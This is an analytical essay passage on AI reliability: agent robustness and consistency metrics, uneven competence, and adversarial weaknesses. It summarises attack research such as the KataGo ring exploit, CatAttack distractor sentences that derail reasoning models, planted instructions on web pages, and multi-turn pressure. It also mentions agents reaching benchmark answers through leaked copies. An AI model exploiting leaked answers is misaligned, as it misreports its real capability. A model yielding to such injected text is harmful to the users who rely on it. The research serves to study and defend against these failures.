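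The study simulated faulty tools by interfering with 20% of the agent's calls to outside services. Timeouts were the most common fault, followed by server errors, rate limits and broken connections, with a few incomplete, garbled or empty replies. The code printed in the study retries a failed call up to three times before reporting the failure to the agent, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran this code as printed, a fault reached the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. An agent that made ten calls per task would then finish about four tasks in five without meeting a fault.

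To change the environment, the researchers altered the format of data but not its content. A flight database might return "scheduledDepartureTimeEst" where it used to return "scheduled_departure_time_est", and 2:00 PM in place of 14:00:00. They made the same kind of change to the names of the settings an agent must fill in to use a tool.

GPT-4o paraphrased each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The simulated customers in τ-bench wrote in a matching style throughout the conversation. Paraphrasing an instruction without changing the task is hard. In one example from the study, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The filtering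 that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and very short outputs, so it would not catch a rewrite like this one, or one that dropped a detail the agent needed.

The robustness score is the same for all three kinds of disturbance:

robustness = min(accuracy under disturbance / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 54% after paraphrase scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that does better under disturbance gets no extra credit.

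Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when nothing changes. If *p* is the share of the five runs in which the agent solves a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

The researchers corrected this formula after releasing a draft. The original version estimated the spread of results with a method meant for small samples from a larger population. For pass-or-fail results, this always overstated the spread, so any task where even one run differed from the others scored 0. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. In *New Paper*, a post announcing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the draft's range for outcome consistency as 30% to 75%. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the corrected results,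 the range is 55% to 87%.

Between those two sets of figures, the team changed the formula and also closed three routes by which agents could reach the GAIA answers, including websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer will succeed however the question is worded, so these leaks could have made agents seem more consistent than they were. The final version also added OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

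| Score | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |

All 15 agents scored lower on paraphrase than on tool faults, and 12 scored at least 0.95 on faults. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server error looks like a bigger problem than an informal request. It is less surprising if only 2% of calls fail visibly. A timeout is also easy to detect, and retrying is the obvious response, whereas a misread instruction produces no error message.

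The damage from paraphrasing depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading usually doesn't change which one it picks. On the open web, a slight misreading can send the agent into a different search, and each later step builds on it. If they are right, an agent that passes its tests in a tightly structured setting could be fragile in a looser one.

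### Sixteen changes behind a score of 0.95

The robustness score compares two averages, so it can hide changes in which tasks the agent solves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 80. The researchers paraphrase the instructions and run it again. It fails 10 of the 80 tasks it had solved, but solves 6 of the 20 it had failed.

| | Succeeds after paraphrase | Fails after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
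| Succeeded before | 70 | 10 |
| Failed before | 6 | 14 |

The agent now solves 76 tasks, down from 80, so its score is 76 / 80 = 0.95. That is close to perfect even though 16 outcomes changed and the agent now fails 10 of the 80 tasks it used to solve. The same score could come from as few as 4 changes, if four tasks broke and none recovered, or as many as 44, if 24 broke and all 20 of the earlier failures recovered.

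An airline that handles thousands of requests cares mostly about the total, which has fallen by four successes in a hundred. But an employee who now relies on the agent for a particular kind of refund, because it worked last week, cares about the ten.

The 16 changes cannot all be attributed to the paraphrase, because some outcomes change even when the wording stays the same. The consistency score can be used to estimate how many. When a task succeeds in *k* of five runs, *k*(5 − *k*) of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree, so the average share of disagreeing pairs is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency). Between two runs with identical wording, the most consistent agent on the tracker would have about 8 changed outcomes per 100 tasks, the middle agent, whose consistency is 0.70, about 19, and the least consistent 28.

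An ordinary agent on the tracker could therefore produce the 16 changes in the example without any paraphrasing. The robustness ratio is the better measure of rewording's average effect, because random changes in both directions mostly cancel out, but it doesn't show whether a particular success will happen again. To separate the effect of rewording from random variation, a tester would run each wording several times and compare the success rates task by task.

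### Instability and graceful degradation

This kind of fragility does not by itself refute the claim that general-purpose AI degrades gracefully, because a paraphrase barely worsens the conditions an agent works in. The flips do show local instability. Near the limit of its ability, an agent succeeds or fails for trivial reasons, and the tasks near that limit include ordinary ones as well as unusual ones.

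A model's performance can change abruptly on individual inputs and still decline gradually on average, just as all-or-nothing results on single ARC-AGI-3 games can average out to a gradual decline. The results on shuffled alphabets and graded paraphrases fit this pattern. The Princeton results neither confirm nor contradict it, because the main experiments apply each disturbance at only one strength. If the ratio is 0.76 at that strength, it could be 0.7 or 0.2 at the next.

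Defenders of general-purpose AI can also point out that inconsistency is an odd objection to it, since rule-based automation is perfectly consistent and still brittle. A conventional booking program that expects a field called "reservation_id" and receives "reservationId" will fail every time until somebody rewrites it. In the Princeton study's terms, its outcome consistency is 1 and its robustness to that change is 0. The lowest score for any agent on the tracker on changes of this kind was 0.82, even though nobody had written rules to handle them. An agent can also be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves only 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15, largely because it fails the same tasks repeatedly.

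This reply overlooks what a user can do about a dependable failure, though I think it is right about the average. People notice the broken booking program within the hour, and once a programmer fixes the field name, it stays fixed. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about two agents with equal accuracy. Operators can find the tasks that one agent always fails on and route them elsewhere, but they can't do this with an agent that fails on different tasks each time, and the agents' own confidence scores often give little warning. The comparison makes rule-based software look somewhat better than it is, since MYCIN's advice on cholera was also consistent and nobody would have noticed the error from the output. But a single test on a cholera case would have revealed that error for good, whereas a single successful test of an agent establishes much less.

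Rabanser and colleagues concede that this might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. They put the accuracy needed for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They note that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the study can't show whether later ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, have changed the trend.

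Running the agent several times and taking the majority result can reduce some of the instability. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs will be right about 94% of the time. This works for questions with a short answer but not for actions such as refunds, which the agent can't try five times on a real account. Voting also lowers accuracy on tasks the agent usually fails. If it solves a task 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes the agent more consistent but also makes the boundary between success and failure more abrupt, a little closer to that of rule-based software.

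## Uneven competence across similar tasks

A model can do one task well and fail at another that looks similar or easier, a pattern called a jagged capability profile. This differs from failing when a question is reworded, because rewording leaves the task the same.

A user can avoid an abrupt boundary by keeping to ordinary tasks, because the boundary is an outer edge. That doesn't work with a jagged profile, whose weak spots lie inside the region where the system seems competent. A pocket calculator has an abrupt boundary and no weak spots inside it. Rule-based programs could have weak spots too, as the car-loan program did.

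### An experiment with consultants

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2023). The consultants first did a baseline task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts.

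About half of the consultants were given an 18-step task to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders rated their answers about 32% higher on average.

The other half received a spreadsheet of a company's sales figures, along with notes from interviews with insiders, and had to recommend the brand with the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

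| Brand recommendation | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 were right less often, but they finished sooner and wrote more coherent recommendations. Those who also had prompt training were right least often, at 60% compared with 70.6% for those without it, although with about 120 people in each group that gap could be chance.

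The researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would fail it, and adjusted it in pretests until it did, so the result can't show how common such tasks are. Each consultant also worked on only one of the two tasks, so nobody had to judge which work suited GPT-4. The experiment does show that the tool could lead experienced professionals to a worse answer, even on familiar material with money at stake, while greatly helping their colleagues on a task of similar difficulty. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet.

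### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared several families of models in which the later members were larger and had more training in following instructions. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but there was no range of easy questions on which users could rely on the improved models.

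The improved models also declined to answer less often. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, pointed to their tendency to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions, getting 50 right, and declines the other 40. Its successor answers 98 of the same questions and gets 75 right. The successor is more capable, but it gives 23 wrong answers compared with the older model's 10, and a smaller share of its answers are correct (77% against 83%).

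Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They acknowledge that these examples are anecdotal, and the models date from 2024. Golsefid's tests are firmer evidence that some of the unevenness lasted into 2025. Models that reliably caught missing information in a sum nearly always overlooked an impossible premise. Most people would expect someone who can spot the first fault to have a fair chance of spotting the second.

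### Gaps between known points

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a mathematical account of how such a profile could arise in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, a number, and the answers wander at random along the line, so that the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ. The AI knows the exact answers at scattered points. Between two known points it draws a straight line from one answer to the other, which is the best guess available. If the known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error for a task at *x* between them is:

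σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

The user may know the AI's average score but not where the known points are. Using the AI on task *x* has a value of 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*, where *q* is the error the user can tolerate, and not using it has a value of 0. The tolerance *q* is small when mistakes have serious consequences.

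Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose planks sag between pylons. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe for them. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

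The same arithmetic shows how a benchmark can mislead developers. Adding a pylon in the middle of either a short span or a long one brings the average span to 3.3 metres. But the average for the person crossing falls from 6.8 metres to 6.6 if the pylon goes in the short span, and to 3.6 if it goes in the long one. Both repairs improve the score equally on a test that counts every span once, so developers working toward that test have too little reason to fix the worst gaps.

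Gans also concludes that scaling up a model raises its general level without making it less jagged. Doubling the number of pylons gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the person crossing still spends 80% of the way on the long ones. This is correct about relative unevenness, but a user's losses depend on absolute error. Consider a user with *q* = 1, which corresponds to an average span of 6 metres. The error on a 4-metre span peaks at 1 in the middle, so after the doubling this user doesn't lose by relying on the model anywhere on the bridge.

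When known points are scattered at random, some long gaps always remain, but they quickly become rare as points are added. Gans's formulas imply that a user who only just breaks even by relying on the AI for everything loses on about 38% of tasks. With twice as many known points, the figure falls to about 12%, and with four times as many, to about 1%. The losses persist only if *q* shrinks as fast as the model improves, which could easily happen, since people tend to hand riskier work to a tool that has worked well for them.

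Gans's model probably overstates the problem because it assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line. People mostly ask about common matters, which training data also covers best, so a typical request may land in a shorter gap than the inspection paradox implies. When he studies how users learn where the AI works, Gans also assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one at anything. Even under this favorable assumption, some improvements go unused. A user who gave up on the AI for tax questions after two bad answers won't discover that the next version can handle them.

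### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Gans treats a weak spot as a gap in what the model has learned. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports an experiment in which models with the same training data failed to very different degrees. The experiment uses small networks of about 40,000 parameters and an artificial game whose right answers are all known.

In each round of the game, the network sees a board of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1. A total of 1 or less turns a hidden switch off, a total of 2 or more turns it on, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low in slot 1, a 25% chance of being medium and a 25% chance of being high. When it is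 on, the chances are 25%, 25% and 50%. The network is trained only to predict which of these three types the next board will be. It isn't explicitly trained to add weights or remember the switch, but it can't predict well without doing something equivalent.

The networks learned the game almost perfectly by the usual measure, with an average error less than one-thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for success. But when Tsiokos fed them selected sequences, such as one high board followed by several medium ones, their worst predictions were wrong by 25 percentage points, the full difference between the odds for the two switch positions.

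In a later run, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Three networks misread 58, 328 and 87 of them, and in 433 of these 473 errors the slot-1 total was at or next to a cutoff. The networks had also learned addition unevenly. A simple classifier could read the slot-1 total from a network's internal state on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other slots, it could read the total on only 5% to 10% of boards, down from about 30% before training.

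The most informative comparisons change one feature of the network or its training and keep the data the same:

- Tsiokos trained networks to report the totals as well as to predict, but the reported totals did not feed into the prediction. These networks misread between 331 and 725 boards. When Tsiokos connected the reported totals to the prediction, the number fell to between 39 and 117.
- Other networks received the exact totals as an input. If each possible total had its own input unit, they misread at most 2 boards. If the total arrived as a number on a scale, they misread between 10 and 317.
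- A network that could already add perfectly lost the ability after a single step of training on prediction alone. In three trials, it still got 13, 2 and 11 boards right out of 128.

Missing data can't explain these differences. Tsiokos concludes that a network may fail even when it has the right information, because the information doesn't reach the prediction, is in a form that is hard to use, or disappears during later training. Even networks that received exact totals sometimes failed, and Tsiokos doesn't know why.

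This is one researcher's preprint about tiny networks, with three runs per condition and large differences between the runs. It is unknown whether language models behave the same way. If they do, the argument from breadth is weaker, because a model could have general knowledge that has no effect on its answer.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes a theory that supports the same conclusion. Training has a finite budget, and effort that improves one ability may do nothing for another, so a larger model with the same narrow training goal will not necessarily be more even in its abilities. Shu and Wei predict that training aimed directly at a neglected ability can revive it. One of Tsiokos's results is consistent with this prediction, since all five totals became readable when the game required all five.

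### Uneven compared with people

Melanie Mitchell regards unevenness as a sign that these systems differ fundamentally from people. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that a person's ability in one skill can often predict their ability in similar ones, but that this is not true of AI. She points out that a system can summarise real books accurately and then summarise nonexistent ones just as confidently. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

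If Mitchell is right, we can infer less from a machine's exam results than from a person's. A bar exam tests a small sample of what a lawyer needs, and it works because people who can answer those questions can usually do related things too. It also assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised large amounts of text from the internet. Mitchell's other evidence is partly out of date. She cites the effect of irrelevant details in arithmetic problems, but these barely affected the models in Golsefid (2025).

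Her claim about skills may also be too strong. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 versions of 19 models on two tests of how many different ideas a model can produce, one general and one scientific. The scores correlated at 0.76, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the other. The tests have almost the same format, though, and some models ranked considerably higher or lower on one than on the other.

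Defenders of AI can reply that human ability is uneven too. Most people can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, though multiplication is far easier to write down as a procedure. This doesn't seem jagged to us because we use human ability as the standard. Dell'Acqua and colleagues include that standard in their definition, which compares AI with expectations based on what people can do. On this view, jaggedness depends partly on the observer's expectations, and AI's abilities will seem less uneven as people learn what to expect.

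The reply is right that the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses has no special authority. But people mostly share the same weak spots and have known about them for a very long time, which is why accountants use calculators and pilots use checklists. Tsiokos's networks were also uneven by a standard that doesn't depend on people, since the rules of the game determine the correct odds for every board.

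### Whether the unevenness shrinks

Whether stronger models are more uneven depends on the measure. Mathur and colleagues asked each model for one idea after another on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, until an idea was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Stronger models varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. But the number of ideas has no upper limit, and a model that averages 30 has much more room to vary than one that averages three. The spread could therefore widen even if stronger models were no more uneven relative to their averages. The study also covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

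Measured in percentage points, a model's performance can become more uneven even as it improves at every task. For example, a model might process four kinds of invoice correctly 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, and its successor 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%. The gap between best and worst has grown from 30 points to 39. The successor's errors are also more likely to surprise people. Nobody would leave the first model unsupervised, but a clerk who has watched the second handle three kinds of invoice almost perfectly has good reason to trust it with the fourth.

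A more useful measure would use pairs of tasks that people judge equally hard, chosen before anyone has seen how a model does on them. Testers would run each task several times and count the pairs in which a model is dependable on one task and poor on the other. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the count falls. The consultants' two jobs wouldn't qualify, because the researchers chose the second to make GPT-4 fail. Anyone who looks for failures this way will keep finding some, however good the models become.

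The ARC results give a rough idea of the trend. Some models still do very well on the original puzzles and very badly on the interactive games, but the leading systems closed that gap within months. But developers had a strong incentive to close this particular gap, so their progress is little evidence about gaps that no benchmark covers.

Reasoning modes may also make competence more even across tasks. Gans treats reasoning as a second, independent estimate of the answer, which helps most where the first guess is worst. In the bridge example, the error is 2 in the middle of a long span and 0.5 in the middle of a short one. A second estimate with an error of 1 reduces these to 0.67 and 0.33, so the long span's error falls from four times the short span's to twice. How closely real reasoning modes fit this model is an empirical question.

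A system needs fairly broad scope before it can have gaps in its competence, so unevenness is different from brittleness in the sense of narrow scope. The boundaries between success and failure may or may not be abrupt. In Gans's model, the expected error rises smoothly from each known point toward the middle of the gap, whereas Tsiokos's networks could be right for one total and wrong for the next.

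Uneven competence is most closely connected to the problem of hidden boundaries. A weak spot that users know about is a nuisance, but they can work around it, for example by sending a certain kind of invoice to a colleague. When users don't know about a weak spot and the system does well on similar tasks, the weak spot is very hard to notice, because each nearby success gives them a reason to trust the system there too. Even a clerk who has found a language model's weak spots may have to find them again when the developer releases a new version, because they can move.

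## Weaknesses found by an opponent

A clerk using a language model finds its weak spots by accident, but an opponent looks for them, so the two cases need different measures of reliability. Average-case robustness measures how often a system fails under ordinary variation, such as the paraphrases in the Princeton tests. Worst-case robustness measures whether any input within a permitted set makes it fail.

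A system can have high average accuracy and very low worst-case accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 sensible ways to word each arithmetic question, and a model fails on exactly one wording of each. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure an accuracy of about 99.9%. Someone who tries all 1,000 will find the failing wording for every question, so the model's worst-case accuracy is 0%.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study from OpenAI, write the difference as two quantities that a developer can try to make small:

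average-case loss = E[ L(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

worst-case loss = E[ max over *t* in *T* of L(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ]

Ordinary training reduces a model's average penalty for wrong answers across inputs. Adversarial training reduces the worst-case penalty by showing the model the most damaging changes to an input, such as rewordings, that leave the correct answer the same. But the developer has to know in advance which changes to include, and nobody can list every change an attacker might think of.

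Image classifiers are the standard real example. They beat people on a well-known photo-recognition test about a decade ago, yet changes too small for a person to see still make them mislabel pictures. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

### A ring of stones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Go programmers measure this search in visits, each roughly one position examined.

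Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It had no other advantage and, like any player, could only place stones or pass.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. Like a fix in rule-based automation, the added rule corrected a failure that someone had already seen.

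So they trained again, this time against the repaired program, and found a different weakness. The new attacker needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the original KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

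In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to human amateurs because its moves work only against an opponent that misjudges rings. In a post quoted on the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave an explanation that he called an oversimplification. A group is usually safe if it has plenty of empty points beside it, or two separate enclosed ones. Wu suspects that the network learned to move along a group in every direction, adding up these points until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and rates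 the group as far safer than it is. This method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and large rings are often safe anyway, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

People can use the weakness too. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that head start would practically never lose to any human or machine.

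### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* whether developers could fix this weakness. They considered Go an unusually favourable case because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and the ring attack is simple enough that a person can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions as a defence. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against a 2023 network using 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues later attacked newer versions and tried two further defences. The win rates below are for attackers trained further against the program they played, which used 65,536 visits per move.

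| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of finding a new attack and retraining against it | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the transformer | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues tested the suspicion that KataGo's blind spot came from its type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. To do this, they had to train their own transformer program, which they estimated played at about the level of the best humans when given 32,768 visits. It had the same blind spot. They now suspect that training by self-play is the cause, since an opponent that makes the same mistakes as the program seldom exploits them.

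After the nine-round defence, the final program lost only a few per cent of games against the attacks it had trained on. The defence did not generalise to new variants of the ring attack, although to a person these look nearly the same as the old ones and are no harder to stop. One new attacker, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

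The defences did help. The same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and blocking a known attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a developer who could find attacks with less computing might eventually block them all. But there may be many kinds of attack. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, using a trick unrelated to rings in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

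These results show that great skill doesn't remove weaknesses that a patient opponent can find, even in a domain with fixed rules. But KataGo only plays Go, so the results can't show whether broad knowledge would have helped, and language models are a better test of that.

### Cats and arithmetic

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used a method they called CatAttack to look for sentences that a person would ignore but that would make a model fail a mathematics problem when added after it. Querying a reasoning model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so they searched on a cheaper related model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o added text to a problem, V3 answered, and another model judged the answer. If V3 was right, GPT-4o revised the text, for up to 20 attempts.

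The search succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems that V3 could originally solve. DeepSeek R1, the stronger reasoning model, failed on 114 of the 574. The researchers checked those 114 by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or 3% of the 1,618 problems.

Three sentences taken from the successful attacks could follow any problem: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. On 225 problems, these sentences raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's output reached 8%, nearly three times its usual rate.

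The tripling overstates the effect because it counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If errors were independent, three sentences with no effect would still raise the error rate from 1.5% to about 4.4%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so chance probably explains only part of the rise, but the results for single sentences are a better guide. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats made no difference to R1, although according to the study's abstract it more than doubled a model's errors.

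Unlike a distracting fact about cats, a suggested answer might reasonably be taken for a hint by a person. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, pressured nine leading reasoning models over several turns of conversation and found that misleading suggestions worked on all of them.

### More time to reason

Extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the time it spends reasoning before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues varied this time in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage that an attacker had filled with text meant to produce a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

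In most of these tests the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, although the models had no training against the attacks. Models needed more reasoning to resist stronger attacks. In a few cases a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

The exceptions came mostly from tasks with unclear rules, such as requests for information with both harmless and harmful uses, where more reasoning helped little. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one. They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules. The testers needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

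Later work has narrowed the finding. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more the closer an attacked input is to the training data, and that models which are already robust gain most. If so, reasoning, like broad knowledge, helps least with inputs that differ most from the training data.

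The results from 2026 are mixed. Most of the reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested were significantly more robust than models without reasoning training. But according to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), irrelevant text that resembles the question makes reasoning longer and answers worse, apparently because the model treats it as useful information. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that irrelevant content in a picture distracts models that reason about images more than it distracts the models they were built from, though both are about equally robust to ordinary image corruption.

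Reasoning may also have little influence on some decisions. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a simple classifier predicted whether each of four open models would refuse a request, using only the model's internal state at the first fragment of its reasoning, with up to 88% accuracy.

Training against live opponents looks more promising. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attacking and defending models that were trained against each other, and the defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. In Go, though, the decisive test was to train a new attacker against the finished program, and that test is harder to pass than a fixed set of held-out attacks.

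### Who is searching

Some people take adversarial failures as proof that a system's competence was never general. The ring attack is their best evidence. If Wu is right, KataGo learned a way of counting that gives the right answer in nearly all ordinary games, but never learned what makes a group of stones safe.

Such weaknesses don't by themselves show that a system lacks general competence, because people have similar ones. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test in which 142 people and 46 language models answered questions about cause and effect. People averaged 71%, and minor changes to the wording or context often led both groups to make similar errors. Few would conclude that people lack general competence. The Go results do show that excellent ordinary play doesn't guarantee a sound grasp of the concepts behind it.

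The opposite view is that adversarial inputs occupy a tiny region that ordinary use rarely enters. KataGo's history supports this. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analyzed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. The ring flaw hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review their games.

This defence assumes that inputs arrive without regard to whether they cause failures. That stops being true when someone has a reason to search for failures, and that person need not be malicious. Suppose a language model screens loan applications and wrongly approves a bad application for 1% of its possible wordings. An unqualified applicant who applies once has a 1% chance of getting through. If he rewrites and resubmits the form 100 times, and the outcomes are independent, his chance is 63%, and he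 may think he is just improving his application. A company whose products are ranked by a shopping agent will adjust its descriptions until the agent prefers them, and its competitors will have to follow. Attackers can also plant text on pages that an agent is likely to read.

An opponent also has to find a weakness only once. Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records, and other players have since used it against several other Go programs. The sentences in CatAttack came from a search on one model and worked on another. A weakness can therefore be easy to exploit even if it was hard to find, and inputs that were once rare become common as soon as people share how to produce them.

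How much worst-case robustness matters therefore depends heavily on the job. A model that transcribes a company's old letters needs little of it because nobody wrote them to mislead a machine, but one that decides refunds from strangers' messages needs a great deal. Its operator can reduce the need somewhat by restricting an opponent's search for weaknesses. In the loan example, limiting each person to three applications cuts the chance of a wrongful approval from 63% to 3%, though it does little to stop applicants from sharing a wording that worked.

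## Confident error and hidden limits

A person can take over from a failing system only after noticing the failure. The hidden boundary is therefore the most serious of the three kinds of brittleness for any plan that relies on people as a backup, because nobody corrects an answer that looks fine.

When a rule-based program gets a case it can't handle, the result depends on whether any of its rules match. If none do, it reports this, as MYCIN did for Legionnaires' disease, and the user can ask a specialist. If some rule happens to match, it gives wrong advice in its usual format, as MYCIN did for cholera. A language model, unless it has been trained to decline, writes a fluent answer that reads much the same whether or not it has any relevant information.

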